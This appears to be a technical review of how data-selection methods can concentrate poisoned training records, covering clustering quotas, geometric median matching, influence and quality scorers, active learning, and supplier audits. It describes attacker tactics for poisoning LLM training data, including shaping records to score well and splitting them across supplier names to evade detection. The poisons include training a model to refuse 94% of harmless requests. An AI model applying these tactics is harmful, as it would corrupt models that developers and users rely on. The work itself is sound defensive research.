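An attacker can get poison into the training set without disturbing the genuine clusters. Suppose an attacker wrote all 1,000 documents in the smallest cluster of the pool described earlier, which had 1,000,000 documents and 100 clusters. The poisoning rate in the pool is 0.1%, and the developer again has a budget of 50,000.

Proportional sampling keeps 50 of the poisoned documents, so the poisoning rate in the subset is still 0.1%. Equal quotas keep 500, which raises the rate to 1%. If k-means divided the planted documents into two clusters of 500, each would have its own quota and the selector would keep all 1,000.

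| Sampling method | Poisoned documents kept | Survival rate | Poisoning rate in the subset | Enrichment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 | 5% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Equal quotas, one planted cluster | 500 | 50% | 1% | 10 |
| Equal quotas, two planted clusters | 1,000 | 100% | 2% | 20 |

The enrichment factor has a simple form. With *K* clusters, one planted cluster that can fill its quota supplies 1/*K* of the subset, whatever the budget. If the planted cluster has *s* documents in a pool of *N*, the poisoning rate in the pool is *s*/*N*, so

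$$\text{enrichment factor}=\frac{1/K}{s/N}=\frac{N/K}{s}$$

This is the average cluster size divided by the size of the planted cluster. A planted cluster of average size gains nothing, and the gain grows as the cluster gets smaller, until it has too few documents to fill its quota. In this pool, 500 planted documents would supply as much of the subset as 1,000 would.

Limits on repetition reduce the effect but do not remove it. In the earlier ClusterClip example, the cap held the smallest cluster to 5,000 of 1,000,000 draws. A planted cluster of that size would therefore supply 0.5% of the draws, half as much as without the cap but still five times its share of the pool.

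Hierarchical k-means could make the problem worse. Its upper levels ignore cluster size, so a planted cluster has the same weight as a genuine cluster a hundred times as large. If the planted cluster is far enough from the rest to stay separate at a top level of 10 clusters, an equal split of the budget allots it 5,000 documents, so the selector keeps all 1,000 documents in it.

All of this assumes that the planted documents get their own cluster, which k-means does not guarantee. If the developer places the 100 starting centres on random documents, the chance that at least one falls on a planted document is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Without a centre nearby, the planted documents may remain a small part of a larger cluster. They would then make up about the same share of the sample drawn from that cluster as of the cluster itself, and if the cluster were larger than average, equal quotas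 would reduce their number. k-means++ spreads out its starting centres, so one is more likely to land in a planted group that stands apart, or in a rare genuine subject.

The attack determines whether training on 500 poisoned documents instead of 50 changes the model's behavior. The calculation shows only that a rule designed to protect rare subjects protects a small group of poisoned documents just as well.

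### Isolated points and k-center

Greedy k-center always adds the example farthest from those it has already selected. It therefore picks isolated examples early, as it did with the outlier at 40, even though it does not use clusters.

Let *r* be the largest distance from any example to its nearest selected example when k-center stops. Every example left out is within *r* of a selected example, so k-center must select any example with no neighbour within *r*. If 1,000 planted documents all lie farther than *r* from one another and from every genuine document, k-center selects all of them. With a budget of 50,000, they make up 2% of the subset, an enrichment factor of 20.

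A tight group has the opposite result under k-center. The algorithm never selects two examples closer together than *r*, so it takes at most one document from a planted group less than *r* across. The same 1,000 documents would then have an enrichment factor of at most 0.02. Keeping the poison together helps an attacker when the selector uses equal quotas, but k-center would exclude almost all of that poison. Scattering it would work best against k-center, so the attacker needs to know which selector the developer uses.

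Zhao and Wressnegger tested greedy k-center on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the images poisoned by Blend. This backdoor attack overlays a faint second picture on a photograph and changes its label to the attacker's chosen class. They trained ResNet-18 networks on subsets of several sizes, with five runs for each, and concluded that seeking full coverage makes a selector more likely to include poisoned images.

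The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The paper plots the results without giving numbers in the text, and it assesses k-center together with two other methods in a single sentence. According to that sentence, the methods had unstable results, failed to remove the poison and so led to a high attack success rate, or lowered ordinary accuracy, but it does not specify which fault applied to which method. The test also covers only one attack, one poisoning rate, one dataset and one network. It does not show that the poisoned images were isolated in embedding space, so k-center could have kept them for another reason.

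### The geometric median

A mean is easy to move because each example's influence grows with its distance. The geometric median removes that advantage. For a pool of *n* examples with embeddings φ(*x*_i), it is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

$$\mu^{\mathrm{GM}}=\underset{z}{\arg\min}\;\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert z-\varphi(x_i)\rVert$$

The geometric median minimises the sum of distances to the examples, so every example pulls on it equally hard, whatever its distance. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so an example ten times as far away pulls ten times as hard.

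On a line, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Suppose the examples are 1, 2, 3, 10, 11, 12 and 40, and an attacker planted the 40. The median is 10 and the mean is about 11.3. If the attacker moves the planted example to 4,000, the mean rises to 577 and the median stays at 10. The attacker could move the median without limit only by planting at least as many examples as there are genuine ones.

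Statisticians measure this resistance by the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For an estimator *T*, a pool *D* and its clean part *G*, it is

$$\zeta_T=\inf\Big\{\psi\ge 0:\;\sup\,\lVert T(D)-T(G)\rVert=\infty\Big\}$$

where the supremum covers every possible choice of the bad examples. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, because a single bad example can move it anywhere, and in a large pool one example is a negligible share. The geometric median has a breakdown point of one half, the highest possible. Once half of the pool is bad, the positions alone cannot show which half is genuine.

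No general formula gives the geometric median in two or more dimensions, so developers approximate it with Weiszfeld's algorithm from 1937. It starts from a guess, such as the mean, and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average in which each example counts in inverse proportion to its distance from the current guess:

$$z\leftarrow\frac{\sum_i \varphi(x_i)/\lVert \varphi(x_i)-z\rVert}{\sum_i 1/\lVert \varphi(x_i)-z\rVert}$$

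Distant examples lose weight with each round, and the guess settles near the bulk of the pool.

### Geometric Median Matching

Acharya, Dhillon and Sanghavi (2024), in *Geometric Median (GM) Matching for Robust Data Pruning*, turned this estimate into a selector. Acharya, Sanghavi and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data*, give a longer account with more experiments. The method adapts Herding, but makes the subset's average embedding match the pool's geometric median instead of its mean:

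$$\underset{S\subset T,\;|S|=k}{\arg\min}\;\Big\lVert \mu^{\mathrm{GM}}-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{x\in S}\varphi(x)\Big\rVert^{2}$$

Here *T* is again the pool. Finding the best subset is impractical, so the method adds one example at a time. It keeps a vector θ that records how far the examples chosen so far fall short of the target, and in which direction. Each step selects the example whose embedding has the largest inner product with θ and then updates θ:

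$$x_{t+1}=\underset{x}{\arg\max}\;\langle\theta_t,\varphi(x)\rangle,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\mu^{\mathrm{GM}}-\varphi(x_{t+1})$$

The choice of target matters because a planted example can move the mean of the pool further than it moves the geometric median. Suppose three clean examples have embeddings A = (1, 0), B = (0.8, 0.6) and C = (0, 1), and an attacker plants P = (−0.6, −0.8). All four have length 1. The mean of the clean examples is (0.6, 0.53). Adding P moves the mean to (0.3, 0.2), while the geometric median of all four is (0.6, 0.4).

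We start θ at the target and select two examples. Herding, whose target is the mean, first picks B. Its θ is then (0.6, 0.4) − (0.8, 0.6) = (−0.2, −0.2), which points towards the planted example P, so herding selects P next. Geometric Median Matching also picks B first, but its θ becomes (1.2, 0.8) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0.4, 0.2), and it selects A. With a budget of three, it would add C and leave out only P.

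The updates also make the selected examples more varied. After the method picks an example, θ turns away from it, so the method becomes more likely to pick examples in other directions. Acharya and colleagues contrast this with selectors that resist noise by keeping only the examples closest to a centre, and so lose unusual but genuine examples near class boundaries.

For a large pool, the developer can estimate the median from a random sample and choose the examples in batches. Acharya and colleagues used half of the training data to estimate the median in their image experiments. Their pseudocode uses a separate median for each batch, so if all of a supplier's records ended up in the same batch, poison that was rare in the pool could form a majority there. Shuffling the pool first would make this unlikely.

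### What the convergence guarantee covers

The main theorem concerns the average embedding of the selected subset. Let *G* be the clean examples, *B* the bad ones, and α = |*B*|/|*G*|, which must be below 1. Let σ² be the average squared distance of a clean example from the clean mean, and ε the error allowed in computing the median. Acharya and colleagues derive

$$\lVert\mu(S)-\mu(G)\rVert^{2}\;\le\;O\!\left(\frac{1}{k^{2}}\right)+\frac{16\,\sigma^{2}}{(1-\alpha)^{2}}+\frac{4\,\varepsilon^{2}}{|G|^{2}(1-\alpha)^{2}}$$

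where μ(*S*) and μ(*G*) are the average embeddings of the subset and of the clean examples. The first term gives the method its advertised speed. It shrinks the distance in proportion to 1/*k*, so a subset four times as large has a quarter of this error. With random sampling from a clean pool, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√*k*, and a subset four times as large would only halve it.

The second term is large and does not shrink as the subset grows. With almost no poison, it allows the subset's average to lie 4σ from the clean mean, although a typical clean example lies only about σ away. The allowed distance rises to 5.3σ with 20% of the pool corrupted and to 22σ with 45%. The bound rules out unlimited damage, but a subset made up entirely of poison could satisfy it if the poison's average lay within 4σ of the clean mean.

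At low poisoning rates, the bound does not guarantee that the geometric median does better than the mean. Poisoned examples that make up 0.1% of the pool and lie 4σ away move the mean by only 0.004σ. The geometric median becomes useful when the poisoned examples are numerous, very distant, or both.

The theorem also assumes that all embeddings lie within a fixed distance of the origin and that the embedding is "characteristic", meaning that two different distributions never have the same average embedding. A subset with the right average then also has the right distribution. Acharya and colleagues suggest using pretrained models such as CLIP, which embeds images and text, but an embedding made of a few hundred numbers cannot be characteristic when the method simply averages it. For example, on a line, a pool split evenly between 0 and 12 has the same average as one entirely at 6.

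The published algorithm also limits the guarantee by removing each example from the pool once it is selected. As the budget approaches the size of the pool, the subset approaches the whole pool and its average approaches the ordinary, corrupted mean, so the convergence must stop before the pool runs out. If 40% of the pool is bad and the developer keeps 80%, at least a quarter of the subset must be bad, whichever examples the algorithm selects.

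Acharya and colleagues also state, incorrectly, that the geometric median always lies within the convex hull of the clean examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. This holds on a line but can fail in a plane. If half the clean examples lie at (−1, 0) and half at (1, 0), and poison making up 40% of the pool lies at (0, 100), the geometric median is at about (0, 0.89), which is close to the clean examples but outside their convex hull.

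### Results on corrupted images

Acharya and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with a ResNet-50 network. In one set of tests, they degraded some images in the pool with noise, blocked-out patches, low resolution, fog or motion blur. In another, they changed some labels at random. In a third, they used two standard methods, projected gradient descent (PGD) and gradient sign (GS), to make tiny changes that cause a trained model to misclassify the images. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of networks trained on 20% of the pool.

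| Corruption | Random sampling | Best other selector | Geometric Median Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.26 | 51.83 | 55.93 |
| 5% of images degraded | 43.14 | 46.78 | 49.50 |
| 10% of images degraded | 43.27 | 47.02 | 48.86 |
| 20% of images degraded | 40.99 | 44.42 | 47.12 |
| 20% of labels wrong | 34.47 | 42.29 | 52.64 |
| 35% of labels wrong | 24.51 | 29.48 | 43.33 |
| PGD changes | 43.23 | 43.60 | 45.41 |
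| GS changes | 44.23 | 44.69 | 49.78 |

The method did best with wrong labels, where it beat the next selector by 10 to 14 percentage points. Acharya and colleagues explain that a mislabelled image tends to look unlike others with the same label, so the method is less likely to choose it. With degraded images, the lead was only 2 to 3 points, less than its 4-point lead on a clean pool, so resistance to corruption may explain little of the lead on degraded images.

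The lead also depended on the budget. With 30% of the pool and PGD changes, random sampling reached 52.86% and Geometric Median Matching 51.80%. With 60% of a clean pool, random sampling reached 71.03%, Geometric Median Matching 70.82%, and selection by forgetting score 73.34%.

Some of the figures suggest that small differences mean little. Random sampling of 30% of the images gave an accuracy of 53.61% on the clean pool and 54.19% when 5% of the images were degraded. In tests with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, Geometric Median Matching scored higher with wrong labels (42.11%) than with a clean pool (40.81%). Acharya and colleagues also say in their 2024 paper that they took the results for the competing selectors from earlier work instead of rerunning them, and the longer paper repeats many of the same figures. Differences in set-up could explain a gap of two or three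 points but are unlikely to explain one of ten.

According to the conference listing for *Geometric Median (GM) Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data*, the method still works when up to half of the data is corrupted. The image classification tests above stopped at 35%. Acharya and colleagues went up to 45% with artificial data, where Geometric Median Matching avoided the corrupted examples much better than the other selectors. But they drew the clean examples around (0, 0) and the corrupted ones around (10, 6), with a spread of about 1 in each direction. The two groups barely overlapped, so this was an easy case for a method that avoids distant points.

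### Poison among normal points

An attacker who knows that the developer uses a geometric median has little reason to plant distant examples. If P in the four-example pool above lies at (0.96, 0.28), between A and B, instead of on the far side, the geometric median is about (0.89, 0.33). The inner products with the median are 0.95 for P, 0.91 for B, 0.89 for A and 0.33 for C, so the method selects the planted example first. The median lies about 0.35 from the clean mean, compared with 0.13 when P was on the far side. Even if the method used the exact clean mean of (0.6, 0.53), it would still select P second, after B. The breakdown point concerns only how far the estimate can move, and a poisoned example can be one of the best matches even for a perfectly accurate estimate.

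Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker can move examples into a normal group while keeping them recognizable. They altered 100 images of the digit 3 so that single linkage would place them in the cluster of 6s. When each image could change only moderately, the altered images still clearly resembled 3s, but the algorithm found only three clusters, one for 0, one for 1 and one for 3 and 6 together. Larger changes worked less well because some altered images had served as bridges between the 3s and the 6s, and moving them farther into the 6s let the algorithm separate the two groups again.

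Whether a backdoor looks like an outlier depends on its design and on the embedding. In a dirty-label attack, a photograph of a ship may be labelled "aeroplane", so a method that avoids mislabelled images could avoid it too. In a clean-label attack, the label is correct, so the method would not have that reason to avoid the image. The embedding network can also hide the difference. Acharya and colleagues computed embeddings with a network trained on the same dataset they were selecting from. If that dataset contains a backdoor, the network may learn it and place ships with the trigger among the aeroplanes.

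The accuracy figures for Geometric Median Matching don't show whether it resists backdoors, because a backdoor hardly changes accuracy on ordinary images. In Zhao and Wressnegger's experiments, ResNet-18 reached 94.49% accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 with Blend poison and no defence, compared with 94.64% on the clean dataset. The attack success rate was at least 95%. A test of Geometric Median Matching against backdoors would have to measure that rate on triggered images and the share of poisoned examples that the selector kept.

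The breakdown point of one half also applies only to the group over which the developer computes the median. If an attacker gives every poisoned image the same label, the poisoned images can outnumber the clean ones in that class while remaining rare in the pool. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images in each of its ten classes. If the attacker poisons 5% of the pool, 2,500 images from other classes carry the target label and make up a third of that class. At 10%, they make up half, and a median computed within the class reaches its breakdown point. In a pool with 1,000 equal classes, the attacker would need to poison only 0.1% of the images to reach that point.

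The planted cluster of 1,000 documents is the extreme case because every document in it is poisoned. It makes up 0.1% of the pool, so it hardly affects a median computed over all 1,000,000 documents. But a developer who set equal quotas and used Geometric Median Matching to choose 500 documents from each cluster would compute this cluster's median from poisoned documents alone and keep the 500 that best represented them.

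## Poison that scores well, and checks on suppliers and selectors

Geometric Median Matching selects records by their position relative to the others. Many selectors for instruction tuning instead score each record by how much it is likely to improve the model, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring records. A supplier who wants to poison the training set then has to submit poisoned records that score well.

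### Scoring by influence

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, describe a selector that ranks records by their influence on a chosen task. The developer collects a few example questions from the task, and the selector estimates how much training on each record would lower the model's error on them. For a record *z*, a question *z*′, model parameters θ and a step size η, one step of gradient descent on *z* changes the error on *z*′ by about

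$$\ell(z';\theta_{\text{new}})-\ell(z';\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\langle\nabla\ell(z;\theta),\nabla\ell(z';\theta)\rangle$$

The gradient ∇ℓ lists how much the error on an example would change with each parameter. If the gradients of the record and the question point in similar directions, their inner product is positive, and training on the record should lower the error on the question.

Short answers tend to have larger gradients, so a ranking by this product would favour them. LESS therefore compares only the directions of the gradients. It also adjusts the formula for Adam, the optimiser that developers normally use for language models. The developer first trains a model on a random 5% of the pool for four epochs, then adds up each record's scores over the four saved versions of the model. Xia and colleagues kept the top 5% of about 270,000 records, and models trained on that subset often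 did better than those trained on the whole pool. The target sets were very small. One had nine questions, one for each language in the test.

LESS performs less well when the developer wants many abilities at once. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared it with random sampling on seven tests. LESS had a higher average at a 5% budget (43.9 against 43.4) but a lower one at 10% (44.4 against 44.9) and 15% (45.2 against 45.7). Influence scores were larger for MMLU than for the other tests, so LESS chose many records that seemed useful for MMLU, yet the model's MMLU score did not improve. The paper's selector, BIDS, puts the scores for each question on a common scale and repeatedly adds the record that most helps whichever question the subset serves worst. It averaged 46.1 at a 15%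 budget.

### Scoring by difficulty and quality

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, score a record by how little its instruction helps the model predict its answer. Their Instruction-Following Difficulty, or IFD, for a question *Q* and an answer *A* is

$$\mathrm{IFD}(Q,A)=\frac{L(A\mid Q)}{L(A)}$$

where *L*(*A*) is the model's average error in predicting the words of the answer alone, and *L*(*A* | *Q*) is the error when it also sees the question. If the question cuts the error from 2.0 to 1.0, the score is 0.5. If it cuts the error only to 1.8, the score is 0.9, and Li and colleagues would call the instruction harder to follow. They discard records that score above 1, where the question makes the answer harder to predict and the two probably don't belong together, and keep the highest scores below that.

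Their model trained on 5% of Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 instructions and machine-written answers, beat one trained on all of it. Three people compared the two models' answers to 100 instructions and preferred the 5% model on 49 and the full-data model on 26. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) describes a selector that still uses the score. It selects examples of Verilog, a language for designing chips, and discards every pair with an IFD of 1 or more.

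Other selectors use a language model to grade the records. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of each Alpaca answer from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 records that scored at least 4.5. In *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) introduced DEITA, which uses two smaller models, one to score the complexity of the instruction and the other the quality of the answer. They trained these models on ChatGPT's rankings of 2,000 records, each rewritten several times to make it more complex or better. DEITA multiplies the two scores and selects records from the highest result down, with a check meant to keep out records too similar to those already chosen.

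Liu and colleagues also compared several selection scores by training models on 6,000 records and having GPT-4 grade the models' answers out of 10. In a pool of good data, selection by IFD gave 5.91 and random selection 5.84. In a pool with more poor data, IFD gave 2.46 and random selection 4.93. A high IFD can mean either that an instruction is demanding or that the answer is bad, so the score can mislead a developer even without an attacker.

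### Why the top of a ranking can concentrate poison

A selector that keeps the top of a ranking concentrates poison exactly when a larger share of poisoned records than of clean ones scores above the cutoff, even if the poison's average score is not high. Ren and colleagues express this as an identity.

Let *r* be the poisoning rate in the pool and *b* the budget as a share of the pool. Let *S*_p be the survival rate of the poisoned records, and *S*_c the share of clean records that the selector keeps. The poisoned records it keeps make up *rS*_p of the pool, and the clean ones (1 − *r*)*S*_c. Together they fill the budget, so

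$$b=r\,S_p+(1-r)\,S_c$$

The poisoning rate in the selected subset is *rS*_p/*b*. Dividing this by *r* gives the enrichment factor:

$$E=\frac{S_p}{r\,S_p+(1-r)\,S_c}=\frac{S_p}{b}$$

Suppose a pool has 10,000 records, 500 of them poisoned, and the selector keeps 1,500. If poisoned and clean records were equally likely to score well, the selector would keep about 75 of the poisoned ones. If it keeps 450 of them, their survival rate is 90% and the enrichment factor is 0.90/0.15 = 6. The poisoning rate rises from 5% in the pool to 30% in the subset.

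No survival rate can exceed 100%, so *E* cannot exceed 1/*b*. A developer who keeps 15% of the pool can concentrate poison by a factor of at most 6.67, and one who keeps 5% by a factor of at most 20. *E* also cannot exceed 1/*r*, because at 1/*r* the subset is entirely poison.

These limits help interpret the enrichment factors that Ren and colleagues report, because they used two budgets. They kept 15% of the pool when they went on to train a model, but only 5% when they varied the size of the scoring model or the poisoning rate. The last three columns of the table follow from the formula.

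| Reported enrichment factor | Selector and poison | Budget | Poisoning rate in the pool | Highest possible factor | Survival rate | Poisoning rate in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.07 | IFD, needless refusals | 15% | 9–10% | 6.67 | 91% | 55–61% |
| 6.67 | DEITA, insecure code | 15% | 6.25% | 6.67 | 100% | 42% |
| 7.04 | IFD, false facts | 5% | 10% | 10 | 35% | 70% |
| 10.78 | IFD, false facts | 5% | 1% | 20 | 54% | 11% |
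| 12.81 | IFD, false facts | 5% | 0.5% | 20 | 64% | 6% |

The enrichment factor rose as poison became rarer in the pool, because each poisoned record competed with fewer others like it and a larger share of them was selected. But the subset contained far less poison than it did at higher poisoning rates, so the largest factors did not occur in the worst cases. At a 1% poisoning rate, the factor was 10.78 and the subset was about 89% clean.

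Ren and colleagues also trained no models for the last three rows. They did train a 32-billion-parameter model on false facts selected by IFD, using the 15% budget. The pool had 5,500 records, 500 of them poisoned, and the training set had 825, 200 of them poisoned. The enrichment factor was therefore about 2.7, so the damage they measured in that model came from poison that was much less concentrated than at the headline factor of 7.04.

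### Utility-hijacking

Ren and colleagues use the term "utility-hijacking" for an attack in which a supplier shapes harmful records to score well, so that they make up a larger share of the selected data than of the original pool. Their attacker is the supplier described earlier, which can rank its own records on a replica of the selector before choosing which to submit.

They tested three kinds of poison. One taught the model to refuse harmless requests, another taught it false facts, and the third taught it to write code with any of three known security weaknesses. They used a 7-billion-parameter model for the refusals and false facts and a 32-billion-parameter model for the code, training each time on the top 15% of the pool.

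| Poison | Selector | Enrichment factor | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals | IFD | 6.07 | Refusals rose from 0% to 94% |
| Needless refusals | DEITA | 0.93 | Refusals rose from 0% to 1% |
| False facts | DEITA | 3.64 | Score on a truthfulness test fell by 7.2 percentage points |
| False facts | AlpaGasus | 0.20 | Score on the same test fell by 0.3 points |
| Insecure code | DEITA | 6.67 | Insecure code in 56, 56 and 41 of 90 cases over three runs, against 0 without poison |
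| Insecure code | IFD | 0 | No model trained |

A selector that screened out one kind of poison could concentrate another. DEITA kept slightly less than a proportional share of the refusals but all of the insecure code records, so a developer who tested it only against refusals would have judged it safe. IFD kept 91% of the refusals and none of the insecure code.

The way each score works may explain some of the pattern. A stock refusal is much the same whatever the user asks, so the question barely helps to predict it. Its IFD should therefore be close to 1, near the top of the permitted range. For AlpaGasus, ChatGPT graded accuracy, which should lower the scores of answers containing false facts. For DEITA's quality score, ChatGPT mainly rewrote answers to be more helpful, relevant, detailed and creative, and a false answer or an insecure program can have all of these qualities. Ren and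 colleagues did not test these explanations.

Selectors concentrated refusals much more when the supplier ranked them before choosing which to submit. Ranking raised the concentration factor from 1.21 to 6.07 with IFD, and from 1.85 to 5.18 with LESS. The supplier did not need the developer's exact scoring model. At the 5% budget, false facts ranked on an 8-billion-parameter model were still concentrated 7.07 times when a 32-billion-parameter model scored them. A larger scoring model did not protect the developer, since with the same pool and budget, the factor for false facts rose from 2.84 to 7.04 as the scoring model grew.

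Ordinary tests would have missed most of this. The model that refused 94% of harmless requests scored 73.0 on MMLU, compared with 73.2 without poison. The model that wrote insecure code did as well as before on HumanEval, which tests whether programs work.

Comparing LESS with random selection shows what selection contributed. The trained model refused 19% of requests when LESS chose the data, but only 1% when Ren and colleagues chose the same number of records at random from the same pool. The survival rate was also lower with random selection, and the enrichment factor fell from 5.18 to 1.11. With IFD, the model refused 94% of requests, so similar enrichment factors can lead to very different amounts of harm.

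For false facts, the model's truthfulness score fell by 5.5 percentage points whether it was trained on the 200 poisoned records that IFD selected or on 200 poisoned records drawn at random, with the same 625 clean records in both cases. The records with high IFD scores were no more harmful than the others, so the danger came from how many poisoned records the selector let through. This comparison used one training run for each condition.

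The insecure code results have a separate limitation because the factor of 6.67 and the insecure outputs come from different versions of the pool. Ren and colleagues trained the models for these results before they narrowed the study to three security weaknesses, then recalculated the selection figures on a reduced pool without retraining.

*High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also found that quality filters removed many openly harmful records but kept some high-scoring records that still weakened a model's safety training.

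A developer can check for this exposure before training. Ren and colleagues put labelled poison into a pool and measured what share of it scored above the cutoff that the clean records alone would set. The share was at most 0.8% in the three combinations of selector and poison where the selector did not concentrate the poison, and at least 59.6% in the other three. The gap is wide, but it comes from only six combinations. A developer can also run the check only for kinds of poison it already has examples of.

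### Poisoning active learning

In active learning, the selector often ranks examples by uncertainty. An image classifier gives each class *k* a probability *p*_k, and a common measure of its uncertainty is the entropy,

$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\log p_k$$

which is highest when all classes look equally likely. Two simpler measures are the probability of the likeliest class (least confidence) and the gap between the two likeliest classes (margin). People label the images on which the classifier is least certain.

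In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked this process with a clean-label backdoor. Their attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can alter some images before they enter the pool, but people still label every image correctly. The developer labels 10% of the pool in ten rounds of 1% and retrains the classifier after each round. The pool consists of blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded images that the classifier had misclassified.

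They report a "poisoned selection rate", the share of the planted images that the selector picks. This is different from the share of the labelled images that are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, with 0.5% of the pool poisoned and a faint wave pattern as the trigger, they measured the following.

| Selector | Survival rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Margin | 35.5% | 30.0% |
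| Entropy | 89.4% | 43.7% |
| Least confidence | 95.8% | 48.2% |

Random selection of 10% of the pool should keep about 10% of the poison. Entropy selection kept 89.4%, an enrichment factor of 8.9 out of a possible 10. This raised the poisoning rate from 0.5% of the pool to about 4.5% of the labelled images. Entropy selection picked nearly all of these poisoned images in the first round, when the developer labelled only 1% of the pool, so about 45% of the first batch was poisoned.

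A high survival rate did not guarantee a working backdoor. When the poisoned images carried a different trigger, entropy selection picked all of them on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, but the attack success rate stayed at 10%, the same as with random selection. Zhi and colleagues' highest success rates, around 94%, also come from SVHN, with the wave pattern and 1% of the pool poisoned. Random selection reached 84.4% in the same test, so selection by uncertainty added only about ten points.

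The attack also depended on access to the classifier. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images on one network and used them against another with a different design or different starting parameters, the selector picked them about as often as random selection would. Networks of similar accuracy made uncertain predictions on different images. Zhi and colleagues suggest combining several selectors or choosing among them at random, but did not test either defence.

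### Testing suppliers for over-selection

Ren and colleagues propose CONCERT, a two-part defence that needs no examples of poison. One part looks for suppliers whose records the selector chooses suspiciously often, and the other changes how the developer selects records.

The supplier test asks how often chance alone would give a supplier so many selected records. If a supplier contributes *n* of the *N* records in a pool and the selector keeps *k*, the probability that exactly *x* of the supplier's records are among them is

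$$\Pr[X=x]=\frac{\binom{n}{x}\binom{N-n}{k-x}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

provided that the supplier's records are no more likely to be selected than anyone else's. This is the hypergeometric distribution. The audit adds up the probabilities for the observed number and every larger one.

Suppose a pool has 20 records, four of them from one supplier, and the selector keeps five. The supplier should have one record selected on average. If it has three, the probability of that or more is

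$$\frac{\binom{4}{3}\binom{16}{2}+\binom{4}{4}\binom{16}{1}}{\binom{20}{5}}=\frac{480+16}{15{,}504}\approx 3.2\%$$

In the insecure code test, DEITA selected 223 records from a pool of 1,488 that included 93 poisoned ones. If one supplier had contributed all 93, random selection would have picked about 14 of them. DEITA picked all 93, which would happen by chance about once in 10⁸⁵ draws.

A developer who tests many suppliers will get some low probabilities by luck, so Ren and colleagues correct for the number of tests. Under Holm's method, the stricter of the two they used, the lowest probability among 20 suppliers must be below 5%/20, or 0.25%, to raise an alarm. When they shuffled records among suppliers, this method flagged at least one supplier in 2.9% to 5.1% of simulations.

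The calculation assumes that all suppliers' records are equally likely to be selected, but developers use selectors because some records are better than others. An honest supplier of 93 unusually good records might have 30 selected. That would happen by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 pools, so the audit would flag the supplier. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and treat an alarm as a reason to review the records, not as proof of an attack. If suppliers differ a lot in quality, a developer could review its best suppliers most often.

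An attacker can also submit records under several names. Splitting alone would not hide the insecure code, because a supplier whose 15 records were all selected would still stand out. The probability of that happening by chance is about 3 in 10 trillion. The attacker would also have to add clean records. For example, the pool might come from 20 suppliers with about 75 records each, six of them controlled by the attacker and each of those six supplying 15 poisoned records and 60 clean ones. If the selector kept all the poisoned records and the usual share of clean ones, each of the six would have about 21 records selected, against 11 expected by chance. The probability of a result that high by chance is about 0.2%, only just low enough to raise an alarm, and adding slightly more clean records would avoid one.

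When Ren and colleagues spread the poison over six suppliers, detection fell steeply. Holm's method detected 28.5% of cases for false facts and 17.25% for insecure code, while the more lenient correction detected 48.25% and 33.83%. The audit also needs reliable records of who supplied what, which a developer gathering data from the open web may not have.

### Requiring two selectors to agree

The other part of CONCERT doesn't use suppliers' identities. The developer starts with its usual selector and adds a partner, choosing the one whose ranking of the pool correlates least with the first. Each record then counts at the worse of its two ranks:

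$$g(i)=\max\{r_a(i),\,r_j(i)\}$$

where *r*_a and *r*_j are the record's percentile ranks under the usual selector and the partner, and 0 is the best. The developer keeps the *k* records with the lowest *g*. A poisoned record in the top 1% of one ranking but only the top 60% of the other counts as 60%, and loses to a record in the top 20% of both.

This rule always fills the budget, and it works with scores on different scales because it uses only ranks. Every selected record ranks above a common cutoff in both lists, but that cutoff can be quite loose. If the two rankings were unrelated, the share of records in the top *t* of both would be *t*², so filling a 15% budget would mean accepting records from the top 39% of each list. Poison that scores fairly well under both selectors can therefore still be selected.

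The tests paired DEITA, the usual selector, with a second selector. With IFD as the partner, the enrichment factor for insecure code fell from 6.67 to 0, and the trained models produced no insecure code in any of the three runs. With AlpaGasus as the partner, the factor for false facts fell from 3.59 to 0.67, and the loss of truthfulness shrank by 75% in a single run. A factor of 0.67 means about 10% of the poisoned records survived and made up roughly 6% of the training set.

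Taking the worse of the two ranks worked better than averaging them. With averaging, seven insecure code records got through, because a very high rank in one list can make up for a poor rank in the other.

The developer could instead switch entirely to the partner, since IFD and AlpaGasus kept little or none of this poison when used alone. Ren and colleagues argue against this because the partner would discard many of the good records that DEITA finds. In the false-fact test, the combined rule kept 96.2% of DEITA's high-value clean records, compared with 51.4% after a switch. In the code test, it kept 89.5%, compared with 60.1%. Scoring 5,500 records with AlpaGasus took about one hour on a graphics processor, which was 14 times as long as with DEITA but much less time than the fine-tuning.

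The results depend heavily on the partner. In the code test, IFD was the only candidate, and it already rejected all of that poison. In the false-fact test, the developer's rule selected AlpaGasus from three candidates. Another candidate, IFD, increased the concentration of the same false facts by a factor of 3.63, so requiring DEITA and IFD to agree would have given much weaker protection. Two selectors with low correlation over the whole pool can still agree about a particular kind of poison, and the immunity results give no reason to expect that a partner that rejects one kind will reject another.

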